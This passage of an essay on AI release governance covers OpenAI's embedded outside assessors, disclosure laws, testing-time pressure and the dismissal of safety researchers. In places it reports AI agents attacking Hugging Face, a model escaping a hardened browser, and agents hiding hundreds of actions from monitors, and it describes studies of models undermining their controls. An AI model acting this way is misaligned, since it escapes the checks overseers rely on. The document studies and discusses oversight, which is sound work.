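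The payment column comes from *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), a news report by the Argentine outlet Infobae. The report also says that METR and Transluce may accept free computing.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether hard tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so while employees were using it, and whether its reasoning would reveal that it was doing so. They can use code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI.

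OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It may not withhold information or request redactions merely because the material is unfavourable. This promise will be hard to enforce because embarrassing evidence about a safety system is often also sensitive. Apollo is better protected by its right to explain publicly how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

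According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions.

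METR examines a narrower subject but has more freedom in how it does so. It can sample versions of the model from the chosen training run, read records of what the model did, and decide for itself what to look for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment covers less than METR had proposed. A second assessment by METR, covering OpenAI's monitoring, was still under negotiation when the company made its announcement.

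Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site at OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December. They will have access to a handful of models with the raw chain of thought, including at least one model that only OpenAI uses. They will also get a selection of OpenAI's tests, many records of earlier runs, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

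Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. This restriction is significant because the public can't test those models either, and the risk they pose inside the company begins before any release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

The term that gives OpenAI's directors an unredacted report from an assessor may be the most useful one for anyone who cares about release decisions. The directors can overrule OpenAI's leadership, but without such a report they depend mainly on what leadership and staff tell them. The report doesn't give outsiders a veto, and the pilot mostly concerns training and internal use. A longer Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would look at how test results affect the decision to release a model.

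### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is the best evidence on the question, because Transluce negotiated the terms and has no obvious reason to understate its access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

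Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they may investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are largely in the assessors' own announcements. The article also quotes METR's October standard, under which an evaluator would ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access" comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions".

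Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four, and it is closer to a specialist contractor than to an auditor. OpenAI pays it, and its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI also considered buying it. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, says Goodfire's managers thought they could create more value by staying independent and selling to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. None of this makes Goodfire's findings wrong, and its tools may help OpenAI catch problems.

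OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It also says it must balance access against security and confidentiality. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear visiting evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. That worry is reasonable, since the same few organisations assess several of these companies.

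Those are good reasons to begin with a pilot, but weaker reasons to announce it without mentioning the promise it does not fully meet. ITPro quotes OpenAI linking the agreements to a different commitment, the White House Accord, under which OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The agreements are still a large step beyond earlier practice. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six Apollo staff working full-time for four months would have about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers.

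*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, sets a more demanding standard. It recommends that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that assessments cover the monitoring of a company's AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' behaviour. OpenAI's pilots focus on behaviour and only partly cover monitoring, and the two with announced lengths last six weeks and four months. A company that chooses when to host assessors can also schedule their work to avoid its most awkward releases.

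Anthropic already had some outside review before its September pledge. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and published the review. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also provides for outside experts to review some Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their views. Reviewing a finished report is much less intrusive than working inside a company with an employee's access. The terms Anthropic gives its embedded evaluators will therefore need the same scrutiny as OpenAI's, beginning with who may talk to them and what they may publish.

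### What laws and agreements require

A voluntary assessment can end when the company loses interest. Lawmakers have required some disclosure, but they have mostly not required outside audits.

| Rule | What it adds | Is it binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Reports to a regulator; outside evaluation, with exceptions | The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding | Legal duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
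| California's SB 53 | Public safety framework; a report with each new model; incident reports | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state oversight office | Yes | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | No | Signed September 2026 |

California's law applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company of this size, but a false statement about safety also exposes the company to a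 public lawsuit.

The law lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore check later whether a redaction was honest.

New York's rules are similar to California's but require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both deadlines apply only after an incident, so they give outsiders no say before release. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315, so developers may face several overlapping sets of rules.

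The EU code of practice covers more of the release decision. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time the model goes on the market, including why they consider the risk acceptable. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. Most of this information goes to the regulator, and the public may get only a summary. OpenAI's summary is the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

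A company that declines to sign the code must still obey the AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has comparable powers under its agreements with OpenAI. Providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission would normally use these powers on a model already in use.

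President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the accounting firm EY, encourages directors to oversee AI more actively. EY sells auditing, so it stands to gain if companies take the accord seriously.

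The auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedure, which none of OpenAI's four assessors will do. In Astra's case, the auditor would ask whether the Safety Advisory Group received both reports before the release, what it recommended, and whether the leadership agreed. An auditor could answer those questions without deciding whether the model was safe. The value of the answers would depend on who appointed the auditor, which records it could demand, and whether it could publish a finding that the company had broken its own rules.

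### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on whether a panel decides better when others can see its work comes from the committee that sets US interest rates. The Federal Reserve had taped the committee's meetings for years to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed going back to 1976. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

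Researchers could then compare meetings where members thought nobody would read their words with meetings where they knew somebody would. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) recorded whether each speaker agreed with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Members were less likely to voice disagreement once they knew somebody would read their words.

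Much of this disagreement would not have shown up in the votes. In an earlier paper on the same committee, Meade (2005) found that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposal in discussion roughly 30% of the time, while formal dissents made up less than 10% of votes. Most members who disagreed in discussion then voted with the chair. If publicity discourages members from voicing such disagreement, the committee loses objections that would never have appeared in the vote count.

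Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as losses. They used software to identify the topics in each statement throughout Greenspan's chairmanship. The economy and the membership also changed after 1993, so simply comparing statements from before and after could mislead. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members should react more strongly to an audience because they have more of a reputation to build.

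Newer members changed more. They covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the economy, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. But they took less part in discussions of what to do about interest rates, and stayed closer to the topics Greenspan raised. Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by whose topics others took up later. Newer members became more influential after the change, so the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

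This doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates. A well-prepared speaker can influence colleagues and still be wrong. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) came closer to measuring whether decisions were correct. They gave laboratory committees questions with correct answers and rewarded members for appearing competent. The committees made more mistakes when outsiders could observe them, because members shared less of what they knew.

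An earlier theory explains how this can happen. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Prat argued that revealing the results of an expert's decisions usually helps, but revealing the decisions themselves can hurt. Suppose everyone expects a competent reviewer to approve a popular product. A reviewer who privately doubts the product will look less competent if she objects, so she keeps quiet and the panel doesn't learn what she knows.

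Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms and the president can't easily dismiss them, whereas members of an AI company's safety group work for the people who want to release the model. They may fear their own managers, who can already find out what they said, so keeping the meeting secret from the public doesn't remove that pressure. Publishing a transcript would add to it, but publishing the group's recommendation might protect members, because managers who rejected it would have to explain why in public.

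### Publishing reasons without helping attackers

Some information would be dangerous to publish. A description of how Astra broke out of a hardened browser could help criminals do the same until the browser's maker fixes the flaw. A list of the questions a model refuses least reliably would show people which refusals are easiest to get around. Details of what a monitor fails to detect could help future models evade it, since they may learn from anything on the internet.

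Computer security experts have long reported flaws privately, given the company time to repair them, and then published. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent attack follows this pattern. It gives the type of flaw, the consequences and the success rate, but no instructions. After OpenAI told them of the repairs, METR and Redwood likewise disclosed that agents could hide hundreds of actions. Delay works less well for knowledge about biological weapons, because no software update can make a published recipe harmless.

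Most of what outsiders need to judge a panel isn't dangerous in this way. They need to know which standard the panel applied, how it voted, its main reasons, what the minority thought, and what kinds of information it left out. The panel can give the full record to someone with the authority to act on it, such as a regulator or a board committee, as Transluce will do with its findings on OpenAI.

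The FDA published its reviewers' disagreement over aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug, before its committee voted in 2020. The briefing papers included a favourable assessment from the clinical reviewers and a critical one from the statistician, who thought the trials didn't show that the drug worked. A panel worried about its dissenters' careers could publish their objections without names. Readers would still see the arguments, and dissenters would have less reason to stay silent.

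OpenAI could have disclosed whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended releasing Astra, along with a summary of any dissent, at little risk. This would have given an attacker less information than the test results the company has already published.

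## Commercial, political and internal pressures on the decision

The people at OpenAI who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation also have to satisfy investors and meet launch dates. OpenAI isn't unusual, since 13 of the 17 people in the RTI interviews named the tension between profit and responsible AI as a challenge. Such pressure can influence a panel without anyone telling it how to vote. If a deadline shortens the tests, the members have less evidence to judge from. Members who see a colleague lose her job after an argument about safety may keep their next objection to themselves.

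### Launch dates and shorter tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o (GPT-4 Omni) in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* says three people familiar with the matter reported that members of the safety team had felt pressed to meet leadership's launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post.

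A representative of the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, agreed with the anonymous critics about the timing. The representative told the Post that the tests had been squeezed and that the team was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but admitted, as Windows Central also reported, that the launch was stressful.

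Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or below. A passing score doesn't show whether one week of testing was long enough to find what the testers were looking for. OpenAI published its full account of the tests, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called this reckless. TechBriefly (2025) adds that GPT-4's testers found worrying abilities only after two months.

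A rough calculation shows how much testing time could matter. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 60 days of testing to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 95% for six months and 11% for one week. If automation made each day of testing ten times as productive, the chance in one week would rise to 69%. To match six months, a week's testing would have to be about 26 times as productive.

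OpenAI relied on automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework, which argued that more frequent releases require tests that can keep pace, with occasional deeper checks to validate them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the framework. Combining automated tests with deeper checks is reasonable, but a panel would also need to know how many of the problems found in a long test the automated tests would catch.

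In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

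Better monitoring might have helped. On 29 October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so monitors from the spring would probably have done worse. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took safety reports seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

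A company can also put pressure on reviewers by how it describes its own past. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared misuse. In a 2025 post on safety, the company treated this as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the staged release had been sensible and that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people with concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the dispute.

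In its post, OpenAI defended releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that this works best when each release differs little from the one before. Astra fit that approach poorly because its cyber abilities put it in a category no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

### When a rival goes first

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework covers what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and leaves OpenAI's own safeguards with less risk to remove. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed the release, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that field, but only under these conditions:

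- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The second and third conditions are useful because outsiders can check them. The first depends on what the company compares the risk with. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a careless rival's release raises this to 5%. If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards, the chance might rise to only 5.2%, because most attackers would use the rival's model anyway. A panel could fairly call that a small increase, but if five companies reasoned the same way, they would together add one percentage point, as much as the risk before the rival's release.

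OpenAI may also have an easier way to take a rival's release into account. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to that judgement. The group could therefore approve weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, partly because of a rival's release, and the public might never find out. OpenAI may intend section 4.3 to apply whenever this happens, but the framework doesn't make that clear. The company doesn't appear to have announced any use of that clause.

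In February 2026, Anthropic openly changed its rules by dropping its pledge to pause. The company said it would instead consider a delay if it was leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping alone while competitors raced ahead.

The argument behind this change is that if one careful developer pauses, less careful ones take the lead. To test this with invented numbers, suppose a careful developer and a careless one are competing to build a powerful system first. The careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the careless one's has a 20% chance. If the careful developer has a 60% chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

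Suppose the careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards, which cuts the risk from its own system to 2%. If the pause reduces its chance of winning to 40%, the overall risk rises to 12.8%, and the argument is right. If its chance of winning falls only to 55%, the overall risk drops to 10.1%, and the pause is worth it. The pause breaks even if the developer has a 50% chance of winning.

Competition is a stronger argument against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and still released Astra on 3 September. A delay of that length costs money, but it would decide the winner only in a very close race.

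The argument also assumes that rivals are more careless and won't follow the developer that pauses. If both systems carried a 5% risk, the pause in the example would help however much ground the developer lost. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and its staff are badly placed to judge this impartially. Rivals also sometimes follow. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, OpenAI matched the promise, though its first agreements fell short of it. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the leaders of both companies also endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research that month.

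Anthropic's new condition could be hard to meet. In a close race, no company has a clear lead, so every company can say that now is not the time to wait. A promise to pause if the main competitors also pause would address the fear of falling behind more directly, although someone would have to verify that they had all stopped.

### Advice that companies bypassed, rejected or may have followed

In 2019, Axon followed its ethics board's recommendation not to add face recognition to police body cameras. Three years later, the company proposed a small pilot of a drone armed with a Taser, for police to use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the pilot. Its members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a pilot would need.

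On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan than the one the board had rejected. Armed drones would be stationed in schools and other public places and connected to surveillance cameras. Board members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine members resigned. They wrote that the company had failed to embrace the values they had tried to instil.

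Smith replied that he had wanted to start a public conversation and regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their questions. The company later set up a new advisory council.

The vote didn't stop Axon, which made its announcement afterward. The public criticism and the resignations came too close together for anyone outside the company to say which led to the pause, but in either case publicity brought it about. Members can use resignation to put pressure on the company only once, however, and the company then chooses their successors.

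An approval requirement can also fail because nobody asks for approval. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without seeking the required approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed the test after the article came out and said the board had later approved the model. Kokotajlo also said that once the board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

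A technical control would be better. If engineers needed an approval code from the board to connect a model to real users, a team in a hurry would have to ask first.

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults, a plan known as "adult mode". That month OpenAI also announced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI. According to the Wall Street Journal, council members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI discussed it with them in January 2026, and one warned that it could produce a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI shelved the plan in March, though the council's opposition may not have been the reason.

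The dates suggest that the council's advice alone didn't persuade OpenAI to shelve adult mode. OpenAI told the council in January that it intended to go ahead, and it kept working on the feature afterwards. The Journal also reported that the company's system for estimating users' ages had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The Financial Times, which reported the decision to shelve the feature, also described concerns among employees and investors. OpenAI said it wanted more research on the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment, which was close to the council's concern.

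The council may have persuaded some of those employees and investors, or they may already have had the same worries. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the council's advice and its own reply. The case is weak evidence that advice works, because the feature was also technically unready and commercially awkward. The FDA's approval of aducanumab despite its committee's near-unanimous doubts is a clearer example, because the agency's reasons are on record.

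### The dispute over the preparedness team

A company can weaken a panel indirectly, by under-resourcing or dissolving the teams that supply its evidence. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of AI smarter than people. Six people familiar with the team told Fortune that the company never delivered it, according to Nolan. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

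In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI disputes the report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff are taking charge of separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. They disagree about whether OpenAI still has a team that looks at all the dangers together. If each specialist writes about one subject, the Safety Advisory Group could miss a danger that arises only from a combination of abilities, such as a model being good at both biology and breaking into laboratory computers.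 The head of safety can prevent this if she has time to compare the specialists' results. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI has described who now combines those results, so it's hard to say whether the change weakened the review.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

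Over the summer, they had been arguing about whether people would still be able to read the chain of thought of OpenAI's models, which reviewers use to catch misbehaviour. Under some proposed designs, the models would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt these designs, and Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, with whom he shared a version without company secrets.

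According to an account in Hindustan Times, The Information published an article on 1 September about a technique in Astra that reportedly made the model more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, the company called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

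The researchers deny leaking to The Information or giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the newspaper's source. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

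Wang gives a different account. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive straight away.

In a statement on 9 October, quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for dismissal. She said Wang's access to the email wasn't itself the problem.

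OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect, and safety employees have to follow confidentiality rules too. But the company hasn't said which act broke which rule, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts. The researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as honest critics, but OpenAI could easily check some of their claims, such as whether a manager authorised Balesni's conversation and whether Wang asked IT to remove her access.

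The dismissals may affect other employees in the same way whoever is right. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, and if he misunderstood the limits, colleagues in similar jobs could misunderstand them too. In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for ending work with outside auditors. The claim about fear comes from people in a dispute with the company, so an independent, anonymous staff survey would be better evidence.

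OpenAI had already fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

OpenAI continued working with outside auditors and signed agreements with four of them in November, but a dispute soon arose over how much they would see. In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, said that OpenAI wasn't giving his team the access it had committed to and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la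 auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

If an employee wants to raise a concern with Apollo and OpenAI hasn't approved that person in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. The rule protects trade secrets, but it also means OpenAI will learn who wanted to talk.

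### Governments that want speed, and governments that want restraint

Governments can press for a particular verdict, most effectively when they are also customers. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful uses to allow.

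On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. In March, a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic.

This pressure targeted the conditions of a deployment, where reviewers often have the most influence. Anthropic kept its conditions despite the risk of losing a large customer, and other companies could see the consequences. A reviewer who wants to recommend a limit on military use must now expect managers to ask how the government will respond.

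Calls for restraint have had less force. After the GPT-4o story in 2024, a White House spokeswoman said the president expected companies to keep their voluntary commitments on testing. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin.

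OpenAI later said its September stoppage lasted 11 days, so when the lawmakers wrote to ask the company to continue the pause, it had probably been over for weeks. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Members of the minority party can ask for such information but can't compel a company to supply it.

### Which protections work

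OpenAI appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms. A fixed term helps protect members' independence if the company's leaders can't end it early or decide whether to renew it. If leaders can renew a one-year term, members have a reason to please them. Even strong legal protections can fail. US inspectors general investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, and the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving the required notice or reasons. A judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

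The evidence for paying reviewers from a separate fund is better, though it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

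The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may account for only part of the effect. A second team can also repeat a smoke measurement more easily than a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. Still, the experiment gives AI companies a good reason to pay assessors through a common fund and let someone else choose them. An internal group's separate budget would have to include computing power, and the group would need a way to check that it was receiving it, because managers can withhold what was promised, as the unfulfilled promise of 20% shows.

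Direct access to the board lets reviewers bypass managers who have already decided. OpenAI's employees can report suspected breaches of the framework, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a director, but this access didn't protect his job. Access also helps only if someone uses it. The two employees who warned about monitoring wrote to executives, and it's unclear whether any director heard about their warning before the attack. A company could instead send every rejected safety warning to the board's committee automatically, so that no employee would have to bypass a manager.

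Whistleblower law protects some of this communication. California's SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the most serious risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. The law doesn't list outside non-profits among the protected recipients, so Balesni's discussions with directors might qualify for protection, but his conversations with Greenblatt probably wouldn't.

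Laws like this can't remove most of the risk for the employee. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Those frauds predate current AI law, and the figure leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous or whose company quietly fixed the problem they reported. Anonymous channels are safer, but in a small safety team, managers may guess who wrote the report.

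The remaining protection is to require decision-makers to give written reasons when they override advice. NASA strengthened its procedures for dissent after the Columbia disaster. In 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the fuel tank. They put their objections in writing but didn't try to block the launch, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, explained publicly why he accepted the risk, and Discovery returned safely.

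The safe return doesn't prove Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed. But everyone could see who had objected and why, and who had taken responsibility. Both officials kept their careers. At Thiokol before the Challenger launch, by contrast, managers withdrew the engineers' recommendation after a private discussion. OpenAI promises to record the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major releases. It could also promise that leaders who reject the group's advice will sign a statement of their reasons and send it to the board before the release.

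## Whether review prevents harm

A refusal is even harder to judge than Discovery's safe launch, because nobody finds out what the rejected AI system would have done. The refusal may have prevented a disaster or kept a useful tool from patients, and the panel's records look the same either way.

Review can also have an effect before the panel meets. The prospect of review may have led the West Midlands Police lab to drop its own project, and other developers presumably fix weak proposals because they expect hard questions. Counting reviews or approvals, as several boards in the RTI interviews did, misses both effects.

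Comparing reviewed systems with unreviewed ones can also mislead, because panels spend most of their time on the riskiest systems. Suppose 10% of a hospital's high-risk tools would cause serious harm without review, and review halves this to 5%. If 2% of the low-risk tools that skip review cause serious harm, the reviewed tools look two and a half times as dangerous, even though review made them safer.

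### What a sound test would compare

A fair test of whether review prevents harm needs two groups of systems that were alike before the review. An organisation could randomly assign proposals to a full review or a brief check, then count serious incidents in both groups over the same period. If skipping the full review seems too risky, a health system could introduce full review at one hospital after another in random order, and compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting.

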